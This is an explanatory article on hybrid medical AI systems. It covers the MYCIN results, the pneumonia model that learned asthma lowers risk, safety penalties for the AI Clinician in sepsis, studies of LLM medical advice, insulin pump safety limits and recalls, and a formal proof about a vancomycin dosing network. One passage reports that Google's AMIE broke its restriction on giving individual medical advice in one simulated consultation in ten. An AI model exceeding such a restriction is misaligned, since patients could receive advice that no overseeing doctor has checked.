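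| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which most raters accepted the drugs (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

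MYCIN beat the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, so it is fair to conclude that it matched the specialists. The patients' own doctors also covered every treatable cause, but only by prescribing more drugs. In six cases they gave two or three drugs when one or none would have been enough.

The low scores reflect how much experts disagreed, and ten cases is a very small sample. Before the test began, someone had also done the hardest part of applying the rules to real patients, which was to examine each one, decide which findings mattered and write them down.

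Hospitals never used MYCIN in routine care, though not because of the quality of its advice. It ran on a large shared computer with no link to patient records, so a doctor had to type in answers to a long series of questions. Critics also asked who would be responsible for a wrong recommendation. Writing the rules was slow because specialists often can't say exactly how they decide, a problem known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The rules also went out of date. For example, doctors came to prefer nafcillin after reports linked the antibiotic methicillin to kidney inflammation, and somebody had to change the program.

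### Warnings that doctors dismiss

Explicit rules did reach hospitals in a simpler form. When a doctor orders a drug, prescribing software shows a warning if the drug interacts with another the patient takes. Thomas Isaac and colleagues reported in 2009 that clinicians in three US states had accepted only about 9% of the drug-interaction alerts they received in 2006.

Many of the dismissals were probably correct. The typical rule checks only whether two drugs are prescribed together, while the doctor may know that the patient has taken both for years, or may have already ordered a blood test to check for harm. But a doctor who is used to dismissing alerts will also dismiss some that matter. Adding another medically correct rule can therefore make the whole system less safe, and testing that rule by itself would not reveal the problem.

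Making the warning harder to dismiss creates a risk of its own. In a 2010 trial, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a nearly absolute block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. Clinicians who faced the block abandoned the order 57% of the time, compared with 14% in the control group. The trial ended early because the block had delayed urgent treatment for four patients.

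### Why asthma seemed to protect people from pneumonia

The best-known warning about relying on learned models alone comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients to hospital and send low-risk patients home with antibiotics. About 10% of the patients died. According to *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017), neural networks were the most accurate of the many methods compared. They scored 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking of patients by risk, while logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 0.77.

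The team nevertheless decided that the neural networks were too dangerous to use. Another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, had produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors the researchers consulted thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner.

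Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die if doctors sent them home, but intensive care reduces this to 6%. If 10% of other patients die, asthmatics will have the lower death rate in the records. A model that learns this pattern perfectly will classify them as low-risk. If doctors then send them home, 20% will die instead of 6%.

The model predicts which patients will die if everyone receives the usual care, but the doctors need to know which would die without it. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) notes that the same model would suit a health insurer, which only needs to predict what will happen.

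The team used logistic regression because it gives each feature of the patient a single visible weight. The weight for asthma was negative, meaning lower risk, and the researchers could set it to zero or make it positive. They could not edit a neural network this way, or find out what else it had learned. It might also have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant women with pneumonia received more intensive treatment.

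In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Koch and colleagues showed that a readable model need not be much less accurate. They trained one on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature, plus contributions from a few pairs of features:

log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + … + a few terms for pairs

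The model learns the shape of every f from the data, so risk can rise slowly up to a certain age and steeply after it. A doctor can view each f as a graph and change it. The model scored 0.858, slightly better than the 0.846 scored by a random forest, a popular method that is much harder to interpret.

The graphs again showed asthma lowering the risk. In a 2022 talk, Caruana lists similar patterns for a history of chest pain, a history of heart disease and an obstructed airway. He also warns that sudden jumps in risk at round numbers almost always come from human habits or policies.

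Rules written in advance might have missed some of these patterns. The doctors would probably have included a rule about asthma, which they already considered a serious risk, but they might not have written that chest pain must never lower the predicted risk. A monitor using their rules would then have let that pattern through. With a readable model, the doctors only had to recognise a mistake when they saw it, which is easier than predicting what the model might learn wrongly, though they can still miss a false pattern that looks plausible.

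The pneumonia study complicates Marcus's argument. He expects learned models to fail in cases unlike their training data, but this model was wrong about asthmatics even though its training data contained many of them. Sutton's remedy of more data and computation would not have helped, because more records from the same hospitals would only have made the model more confident. The symbolic rule learner learned the same false association as the statistical models, but people could read it in the rules. This supports the assurance claim but not the capability claim.

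### Penalties for unsafe sepsis treatment

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors raise the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and, if these are not enough, vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that no single blood pressure target suits every patient and that doctors still disagree about how to balance fluids against vasopressors.

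In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning program that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, they trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients, divided into four-hour blocks. In each block, the program assigns the patient to one of 750 states, each covering patients with similar measurements, and picks one of 25 dose combinations. Training rewarded treatment sequences if the patient was alive 90 days later and penalised them if the patient had died.

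This method has the same weakness as the pneumonia models, because doctors give the most drugs to the sickest patients and don't record everything they see. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid lost through the skin and breath, which isn't in electronic records. The program might therefore advise giving more fluid to a patient even when the doctor at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much.

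Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, added explicit knowledge to the AI Clinician. They defined four kinds of unsafe decision from medical literature and expert opinion, and counted how often doctors had made them at 984,269 decision points in the records:

| Unsafe decision | Times the situation arose | Share in which doctors made the unsafe decision |
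|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure: no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure: the maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins: no fluid | 661 | about 54% |
| Normal blood pressure but signs of too much fluid: the maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

They then retrained the program with a soft constraint, a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision. This reduced the number of unsafe decisions the AI Clinician would have made by only about 6%, from 20,079 to 18,929. Doctors had made 21,489. The retrained program would have made 12% fewer than the doctors, but about half of that improvement was there before retraining.

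A hard constraint would have removed all of them, since a program can check each condition by comparing a few numbers. But that might be unwise, because a strict rule would force treatment on some patients who don't need it. Festor and colleagues found that the patients whom doctors left untreated despite low blood pressure were often less ill in other respects, so some of those decisions may have been deliberate and correct. There is also no agreed threshold for low blood pressure. A soft constraint makes sense when the rule is doubtful, as long as a doctor reviews the result, but a machine that gives drugs without waiting for approval needs firmer limits.

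No patient in the study received the doses the retrained program recommended, so the records can't show whether it would save more lives. The program's estimated score fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining, while the doctors scored 0. Part of that drop is automatic, because the new scoring subtracts points for unsafe decisions.

### A guarantee about billing codes

Hospitals translate each patient's diagnoses into standard codes, called ICD-10 codes, for billing and statistics. Language models can do this from a doctor's notes but sometimes invent codes. Yu (2025), in *Hybrid-Code v2*, presents a hybrid system with "zero-hallucination" coding in its title. A language model proposes codes, and five checks decide which to keep:

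1. The code must exist in the official codebook.
2. The notes must contain evidence for it.
3. The notes must not deny the condition, as in "no evidence of pulmonary embolism".
4. The patient must have the condition now, not only in the past.
5. The code must not conflict with another code that the rules exclude.

The guarantee covers only the first check, which looks up each code exactly and so prevents the system from outputting one that does not exist. The checks for evidence, denial and timing use approximate methods, and Yu acknowledges that they guarantee nothing. If a note reads "the patient's mother has diabetes", for example, the system could assign diabetes to the patient without breaking its guarantee, because the code exists and the note mentions the disease in the present tense without denying it.

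In a test on 5,000 sets of notes, 88% of the codes the system assigned were correct, according to the results table, though the abstract gives the figure as 92%. The other 12% in the table were real codes but the wrong ones. The system also missed 18% of the correct codes. GPT-4 on its most predictable setting got 92% of its assigned codes right but missed more of the correct ones.

Some of the other figures cannot be right. With a more random setting, GPT-4 supposedly got 90% of its codes right while 18% did not exist, which adds up to more than 100%. Switching off the check for denied conditions supposedly raised the hybrid's share of non-existent codes from zero to 8%, even though the codebook lookup was still on and should have rejected them all. The guarantee doesn't depend on these measurements, but the measurements are weak evidence that the hybrid is better at coding than its rivals.

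The guarantee does not require this particular system, either. An engineer could add the same lookup to GPT-4 in a few lines of code, but Yu did not include that version in the comparison. Explicit rules can also include a learned model's mistakes. The hybrid expanded its knowledge base automatically, and a manual check of 200 new entries found 14 that linked a condition to the wrong category of code and another 22 that were not specific enough.

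### Do language models give safer advice when they can look things up?

Many medical products now use retrieval, in which software searches medical articles or guidelines and gives the language model relevant passages before it answers. Retrieval supplies explicit knowledge but doesn't force the model to follow it, and the model can still misapply what it reads, as GPT-4 did with the tacrolimus protocol.

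Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested whether the advice of such systems could harm patients in *First, do NOHARM* (2025). They built 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and added ten variants of each with details that shouldn't change the answer. They listed 4,249 possible actions across the cases, and three doctors rated how much each would help or harm the patient. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed. In one case, a cancer patient had reacted badly to an infusion of the drug nivolumab, and her doctor asked whether she could continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and involving her cancer specialist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with precautions.

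If doctors followed the advice exactly, it could cause severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst. The four retrieval products had lower error rates than any of the 20 language models without retrieval. Irrelevant details made every system's answers worse, but affected the retrieval products less.

These results favour explicit knowledge but don't isolate its effect, because the retrieval products also have their own instructions and may use different underlying models. When Wu and colleagues added a prompt asking for complete recommendations, the plain models improved and the retrieval products got worse. The researchers suggest that the products already had carefully tailored instructions, which the new prompt may have disrupted. If so, those instructions could also explain part of the products' lead. A cleaner test would run the same model with the same instructions,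 with and without retrieval.

Another study reached the opposite conclusion. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone compared two retrieval products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better on two standard benchmarks and on 100 real questions from doctors. Critics objected that the general models may have seen the benchmark answers in training. This is a serious problem for the benchmark results, but it matters less for the 100 real questions, because doctors judged those answers without knowing which system had written them. However, doctors may prefer fluent answers even when they are no safer.

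Commercial interests make the dispute harder to settle. OpenEvidence accused the NYU researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, which the researchers deny. A later study found OpenEvidence better than the general models, but the company helped design the study's data collection and paid the doctors who judged the answers. The NOHARM study is the most informative of the three about safety because it scores the harm each action could do, though none of the three measured what happened to patients.

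### Restricting what the system may say

Explicit rules can also limit the system's role. The guardrailed version of AMIE, a Google research system that holds medical conversations, asks about the patient's symptoms and history but must not give individual medical advice. It drafts a diagnosis and a plan, and a doctor reviews them before the patient sees either.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) compares AMIE with primary care doctors and with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 60 simulated consultations, all under the same restriction on giving individual advice. AMIE withheld such advice in 90.0% of consultations, about as often as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants (91.7%) and more often than the doctors. It also asked about 64.2% of the warning signs of serious illness, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for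 the two human groups. Its proposed diagnoses and plans were also better.

AMIE broke the restriction in one consultation in ten, so it was not a hard constraint. The study did not compare AMIE with an unrestricted version, so it shows that the system can work well under the restriction but not that the restriction made patients safer. Withholding advice until a doctor has checked it could prevent a harmful recommendation, but it could also delay an urgent one, as the block on warfarin did.

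### Errors of omission

More than 80% of the severe errors in the NOHARM study were omissions. The share is this high partly because the grading program often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. By this count, a safety monitor that blocked every harmful recommendation would still have prevented less than a fifth of the severe errors.

Blocking too much advice would do more harm than blocking none. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of the cases, more than following the advice of any system they tested.

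Rules can also require actions. Yu and colleagues credited MYCIN's success in 1979 partly to its systematic approach, since the program never left out a rare disease once someone had added it. In one case, a week of headaches before admission was a subtle sign of tuberculous meningitis, which several of the human prescribers failed to treat. A hospital could have a language model draft a plan, then use a checklist to find what is missing. The NOHARM study did not test this combination, but it tested a second language model as a reviewer. This helped when the final reviewer was a strong model, and models from a different company worked better as reviewers than a model checking its own answer, probably because different models make different mistakes.

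Someone still has to act on what the checklist or the reviewer finds. In the randomised part of the NOHARM study, 101 doctors each wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Their plans were better when they could use AI, but still worse than those of the best models alone. Doctors who used the chatbot exchanged fewer than two messages per case on average, and often left out good suggestions it made. If they had included all of them, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the chatbot's.

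But Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital who likes OpenEvidence, told Spichak that following all its recommendations for every patient would be "crazy" and a huge waste of resources. A checklist that flagged every possible omission would create the same problem as drug-interaction alerts, so its designers would have to choose the few omissions serious enough to justify interrupting a doctor.

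## How do machines that dose drugs stay within hard limits?

Automated insulin pumps check every dose against explicit limits, because nobody approves the dose before the pump gives it. The limits are good at preventing overdoses as long as the glucose reading is right, but they don't help much when a patient gets too little insulin.

The pumps treat type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes no insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood. Patients try to keep their glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Too little insulin lets it rise above 180, and too much drives it below 70, which can cause unconsciousness or death. Trials therefore report the share of time patients spend between these limits. According to *Nutrition therapy in the era of automated insulin delivery*, automated delivery is now the standard of care under international guidelines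 and adds 10.9 percentage points to that share, or about 2.6 hours a day.

### The control loop

An automated insulin system repeats four steps every few minutes:

1. A sensor measures glucose in the fluid just under the skin.
2. A program predicts where the glucose level is heading.
3. The program calculates a dose.
4. A pump delivers the dose under the skin.

The glucose reading lags behind the level in the blood and insulin takes time to work, so a program that responds only to the current reading responds late. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* describes two main types of controller. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control reacts to how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. Model-predictive control (MPC) uses equations for how glucose responds to insulin to forecast the effect of possible doses. Those equations are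 explicit knowledge, and engineers can adjust them to each patient.

Manufacturers call most of these products "hybrid" closed loops, which in diabetes care means that the user still doses insulin for meals by hand. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* notes that people often misjudge or forget their carbohydrates. In *The CRUMB study*, 20 children aged 11 to 18 ate breakfasts containing 30 grams of carbohydrate, sometimes without entering them in the pump. After these unannounced breakfasts, glucose peaked lower on a Medtronic pump with PID control than on a Tandem pump with MPC. The pumps differ in more than their controllers, but the result suggests that predictive control such as MPC doesn't guarantee better glucose control than a reactive method such as PID.

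### One dose, with a working sensor and a faulty one

A few rules can limit an insulin dose, whichever controller proposes it. One rule caps any single dose. Another subtracts an estimate of active insulin, which is insulin from earlier doses that has yet to take effect, from the proposed dose. A third suspends all delivery, including the slow background supply, when the program predicts low glucose. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G adds an active-insulin estimate to its PID controller, and a patent, *Safety constraints for a control algorithm based drug delivery system* (2023), describes constraints that use predicted glucose.

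Suppose one unit of insulin eventually lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, the target is 110, and insulin fades evenly over five hours. (All these figures are invented, and real products use curves instead of an even fade.) The patient took 2 units two hours ago:

active insulin = 2 × (1 − 2 ÷ 5) = 1.2 units

The sensor now reads 250, and a learned controller proposes 2.5 units. The program calculates the most it can allow:

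insulin needed = (250 − 110) ÷ 50 = 2.8 units

largest permitted dose = 2.8 − 1.2 = 1.6 units

The pump gives 1.6 units, and glucose should settle at 110. The full 2.5 units would have taken it down to 65. A cap of 3 units per dose would not have prevented this mistake, because it doesn't account for the earlier dose.

The same rules give very different results when the sensor is wrong:

| Sensor | True glucose (mg/dL) | Reading (mg/dL) | Dose given (units) | True glucose once the insulin has acted (mg/dL) |
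|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 250 | 250 | 1.6 | 110 |
| Reads too high | 190 | 250 | 1.6 | 50 |
| Reads too low | 250 | 120 | none | 190 or more |

With the sensor that reads too high, the correct limit would have been 0.4 units, so the patient gets four times too much insulin. If the sensor is still reading 60 too high when the true level is 50, it will show a healthy 110 and the suspension rule will not trigger. With the sensor that reads too low, the program predicts that glucose will fall from 120 to 60 and stops all insulin for a patient who needs more.

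The active-insulin rule can also be too strict when the sensor is accurate. If the patient took the earlier 2 units for a meal that is still digesting, that insulin is needed to cover the meal, and subtracting it from the new dose gives the patient too little.

Glucose sensors that read too low have injured people. *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, a notice from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes one such fault in Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. The main risk the notice describes is that people who trust a low reading will skip insulin or eat too much, and it does not give separate figures for people with automated pumps. Abbott advised patients to check with a blood glucose meter whenever a reading did not match their symptoms, which is a good independent check but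 one they can't perform while asleep.

### Pumps that stop for no reason

Faults in a pump's explicit software can also cause harm. In February 2025, Tandem Diabetes Care, a US manufacturer, told some users to switch off the automatic part of their pumps. According to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025), the software misjudged the glucose trend across a gap in the sensor data if a reading at either end was above 255. The pump could then give too much or too little insulin. The record for the Mobi model lists only 85 pumps.

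A much larger recall began that August. When certain Tandem pumps used Dexcom's G7 sensor, a defect could trigger an unexpected automatic correction dose and lead to low glucose. RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026* (2025) lists 122,958 affected units.

The recall with the most reported injuries involved a false alarm. Pumps monitor their tubing for blockages, which stop insulin from reaching the user. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that some of Tandem's Mobi pumps detected blockages that weren't there and suspended delivery until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* describes another fault, in which Mobi software wrongly detected a motor failure.

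The blockage check is a safety monitor, and it responded by stopping insulin delivery, the natural fallback if the feared harm is an overdose. For someone whose body makes no insulin, stopping is safe only for a short time, so engineers have to count false alarms as a hazard as well as missed blockages.

Calculating injury rates from these counts would require knowing how many people used the devices and for how long. But none of the notices lists a learned model as a cause, so the recalls are not evidence for keeping explicit software over a learned model. A learned controller would not have fixed the faults either, because it would use the same sensor readings and the pump's alarms could still stop it.

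### A neural network that copied the controller

Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia ran what he called the first clinical trial of an artificial pancreas driven by a trained neural network. They started with a working MPC controller instead of having the network discover how to dose insulin, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)* describes the network as an implementation of that controller.

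Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes used both versions in random order during supervised stays at a hotel, with the same meals and activities each time. University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) gives the length of each session as 20 hours, of which the experiment took up 18. These are the results, with the more exact figures from *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*:

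| | Neural network | Original controller |
|---|---|---|
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 86.1% | 87.5% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Computation needed | one-sixth | – |

The network's advantage was efficiency, which matters because a pump has a small processor. The trial was a feasibility study and was too small to show that the network was as good as the original. According to its registry entry, it lacked the statistical power for a formal test.

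It is also weak evidence that explicit limits can keep a learned controller safe. All the participants normally used Control-IQ, Tandem's commercial system, which has a dedicated module against low glucose, but the researchers disconnected it during the hotel sessions. The university's account and the registry entry describe human supervision as a safeguard but mention no separate software limit around the network.

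The Virginia group then shrank the network further and let people use it at home. In *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), six adults spent a week on their usual care and a week on the new system, which could work without meal announcements. Time in range was 66.4% with the network and 63.3% with usual care. Time below 70 mg/dL was 1.6% with the network and 0.9% with usual care, a difference of about ten minutes a day. With only six people, both differences could easily be due to chance, but the increase in low glucose is the more important one to check in a larger trial.

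The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that this small network's doses differed from the original algorithm's by less than 0.032 units in 99% of commands, and did not differ when glucose was below 70. That is impressive for a network that takes up 11 kilobytes. But if the system issues a command every five minutes, the remaining 1% comes to about three commands a day, and the 99% figure doesn't give the upper bound on their error that a hard limit would.

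Full automation doesn't require a learned controller either. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes a study at a residential camp in which 16 adolescents used open-source dosing software for three periods of three days each: one with carbohydrate amounts entered, one with rougher meal announcements and one with no announcements. Average time in range was about 80% or higher in all three periods.

Other researchers combine learning with existing controls. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* pairs a doser trained by reinforcement learning with a limiter. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* is a registry entry for a crossover trial that compares the Virginia group's automated system with and without an added module, also trained by reinforcement learning. Its results should be better evidence of the value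 of learning than the hotel trial's, because the added module does more than imitate the old controller.

Engineers could instead replace only the prediction step with a network, but this weakens the limits because the suspension rule acts on predicted glucose and fails if the prediction is wrong. Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022) therefore focused on confidence in the network's predictions in their safety argument for a learned controller. A backup rule that uses only the current glucose reading would not be affected by the network's errors, but it would act later.

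### A proof about an antibiotic

Trials with six or 15 people can't rule out rare overdoses. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) set out to prove that a dosing network never exceeds an upper limit, however long the treatment lasts. The group includes Belle, Marcus's co-author. The network doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that hospitals use against severe infections. Too little may not cure the infection, and too much can damage the kidneys. Sirman and colleagues cite a finding that 31.7% of patients in clinical practice had such damage.

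Their network takes five inputs (the drug's level in the blood, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight) and proposes a dose every 12 hours. As in the hotel trial, the network learned from an explicit controller, imitating about 2,400 doses that a rule-based program had given to 50 simulated patients over 24 days.

The property they check is simple:

current level + highest rise from the new dose ≤ safe limit

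The rise comes from a standard equation that treats the body as a single container. The drug enters the blood at a rate set by the absorption constant kₐ and leaves at a rate set by the elimination constant kₑ. V is the volume that the drug spreads through:

rise after t hours = dose × kₐ ÷ [V × (kₐ − kₑ)] × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

The curve peaks at t = ln(kₐ ÷ kₑ) ÷ (kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. For a given patient, the height of the peak is the dose multiplied by a fixed number. Programs that verify neural networks can handle such proportional relations, but not the whole curve.

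With invented constants of 1 per hour for absorption, 0.1 per hour for elimination and 50 litres for the volume, the drug level peaks about 2.6 hours after a dose, and each 1,000 mg raises it by at most 15.5 mg per litre. If the limit is 40 mg per litre and the patient's level is 25, the network may propose no more than 968 mg.

Sirman and colleagues use a verifier called Marabou to check the property for every combination of inputs in the permitted ranges. These ranges cover ages 18 to 89, weights 50 to 100 kg, temperatures 36.5 to 40 °C, white cell counts 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre, and any drug level up to the limit.

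That check covers one dose. To extend it to any number of doses, they wrote a proof in Rocq, a proof checker like Lean. The proof uses induction:

1. The property keeps the level within the limit after the first dose.
2. Before each later dose, every earlier dose has passed its peak, because the time between doses is at least the time to the peak. Whatever remains of those doses can only fall.
3. After the new dose, the level therefore can't exceed the level at that moment plus the new dose's highest rise, and the property keeps this sum within the limit.
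4. The same reasoning applies to the next dose, and to every dose after it.

In the example, the level falls to about 14 in the 12 hours after the 968 mg dose, and the property then allows a dose of up to about 1,680 mg. As long as the patient's drug level follows the equation, there is no need to simulate a month of treatment to know that the limit holds.

### What the proof takes for granted

| Assumption | How it can fail |
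|---|---|
| The body is one well-mixed container | More accurate models of vancomycin use several compartments |
| The patient swallows the drug | Hospitals give vancomycin for severe infections into a vein, because the gut absorbs very little of it |
| Absorption, elimination and volume are known and constant | Elimination slows when the kidneys fail |
| The controller receives the exact drug level before each dose | Blood tests have errors, and results take time |
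| Doses are at least as far apart as the time to the peak | Absorption may be unusually slow |
| The patient starts below the limit and within the permitted ranges | Some patients weigh more than 100 kg |
| A dose below a tiny threshold counts as zero | Very small doses still add a little drug |

The assumption about kidneys is the most troubling, because the harm the limit is meant to prevent would change the constants the proof depends on. An error in the measured level has a more direct effect. If the test shows 25 when the true level is 35, the 968 mg dose brings the patient's level to about 44, above the limit of 40.

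The theorem also limits the true level only for patients who start with no vancomycin in their blood, because its running total counts the controller's doses but omits any drug already there. In the example, about 7.5 of the original 25 mg per litre remains after 12 hours, so the running total is 6.5 when the true level is 14. With a running total of 6.5, the property would allow about 2,160 mg, enough to push the true level above 44. Measuring the true level before each dose would avoid this. The proof also looks easy to repair, since once the body has absorbed the leftover drug, its level only falls too.

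No patient has received a dose from this network. Sirman and colleagues wanted to demonstrate the method rather than build a good dosing system, so they did not evaluate how well the network treats patients, even in simulation. The property sets no minimum dose, so a network that gave everyone almost nothing would satisfy it but leave the infections untreated.

### Why dosing is a favourable case

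Even with these gaps, engineers can specify and check far more about a dose than about most medical decisions. A dose is a single number, a few equations roughly describe its effect, and a blood test or sensor measures the result. In sepsis, by contrast, doctors disagree about how to balance fluids against vasopressors. Diagnosis is even harder to specify, because no short list of variables covers everything that might be wrong with a patient.

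The equations fit typical patients best, and trials tend to recruit typical patients. The hotel trial excluded people who were pregnant, had significant heart disease, or had recently had severe low glucose with a seizure or loss of consciousness. Those exclusions protected volunteers, but they leave the least evidence about patients for whom a dosing error could be most dangerous. A program can block dosing for anyone outside its permitted ranges, but it can less easily detect a patient of ordinary age and weight whose body responds unusually.

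Preventing underdosing is difficult even in typical patients. A pump can always stay below an upper limit by withholding the drug, but staying above a lower limit means giving more, which can kill if the reading is wrong. The pump may also be unable to deliver the dose. MLO's *NIH-supported trial shows artificial pancreas improves blood glucose control in young children* describes a trial of automated insulin delivery in which one child developed diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood from lack of insulin, because the pump's tubing failed.

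## What can be proved about a hybrid system?

Engineers can prove that a hybrid system never leaves a set of safe states, provided that the facts it receives are accurate within a stated bound and the world behaves as their model assumes. The vancomycin proof had this form. A simpler case is a driverless car that approaches a red light at 20 m/s. If the car can always brake at 4 m/s² or more, it needs at most 50 metres to stop. If its distance reading can be wrong by up to 2 metres, its safety monitor has to start braking before the reading falls below 52. The engineers can then prove this theorem:

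*If the distance reading is never wrong by more than 2 metres, the car recognises the red light in time, and the brakes always deliver at least 4 m/s², then the car never crosses the stop line on red.*

The theorem guarantees nothing if any of its conditions fails. If the distance reading is 5 metres too long, the car starts braking 47 metres from the line and crosses it at about 5 m/s (18 km/h). Someone therefore has to justify the conditions, as well as write the specification and prove that the program meets it.

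### Turning a law or a guideline into logic

In most of the hybrids described so far, the people who built the system also wrote its rules, so one blind spot can affect both. Outside requirements exist, but Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that they are scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unwritten expectations. Even "maintain a safe distance" has no exact meaning until someone specifies the context and the uncertainty it must allow for.

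Engineers often write specifications in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. A first attempt at the Texas school bus law might be:

*Always: if a school bus ahead has stopped with its signals on, the car is stationary until the bus moves.*

This formula has two faults that a person reading the law would hardly notice. It requires a moving car to be stationary the instant the signals come on, so it has to be changed to allow time to brake. And in standard temporal logic, "until" also requires the bus to move eventually, so if the bus breaks down, a car that waits behind it forever has violated the formula. Engineers who notice this can use a weaker version of "until" that doesn't require the bus to move.

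Language models can do some of the translation. In Zheng and colleagues' TARGET system, a language model rewrites traffic regulations in a small formal language, and conventional software checks the result and builds simulator tests from it. Software can reject a badly formed rule but can't easily detect a missing exception in a well-formed one, so a person still has to compare the rule with the law.

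Clinical guidelines can also contain conflicts. If a patient already takes a high dose of gabapentin, there may be no dose for tomorrow that obeys both the label's limit for the patient's kidney function and its rule that any reduction must take at least a week. Once both rules are written in logic, a solver can find such patients, but choosing which rule should give way requires medical judgement. A doctor might apply the limit only after the week of reduction, and the theorem about the program would then have to permit doses above the limit during that week. Waymo's engineers faced the same kind of choice when they ranked waiting for a school bus above clearing the way. Zheng and colleagues list detecting and resolving conflicting requirements among the open problems.

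Some researchers try to avoid translating every rule into logic. In *RepV*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) have a language model judge whether a plan obeys a rule in plain English. To learn when to trust that judgement, they run example plans whose rules also exist in logic through a model checker, a program that examines every possible course of a plan. They then train a small network to recognise when the language model and the model checker agree. The method was more than 90% accurate in four settings, including simulated driving. It also gives a "probabilistic guarantee", an estimate of the chance that its verdict is right, which assumes that new plans resemble the ones used for calibration. The paper's use of "safe" can mislead, because it covers any plan on which the language model and the model checker agree, even if both find that the plan breaks the rule.

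### What a verifier can establish about a neural network

The stop-line theorem doesn't depend on how the driving network chooses its commands, because the monitor can overrule them. Engineers have to examine a network itself when it supplies the facts the monitor uses, or when its output reaches the patient unchecked, as with the vancomycin network. They do this with a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a given range.

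The simplest method is bound propagation, which calculates the range of each unit in the network from the ranges of the units before it. Many networks use units that compute ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Take a tiny network whose input x lies between 0 and 1 and whose output is

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

The output is always 0. Bound propagation finds that each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so it places y between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are correct, but they are loose because the method ignores that both units receive the same x. The verifier therefore can't confirm the safety property that y never exceeds 0.5, although it is true. Loose bounds lead to false alarms, but they never cause the verifier to certify a network that breaks the property.

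One remedy is to split the range of x and bound y on each part. The same method puts y between −0.5 and 0.5 both for x between 0 and 0.5 and for x between 0.5 and 1, which proves the property for the whole range. Ten equal slices would narrow the bounds to ±0.1.

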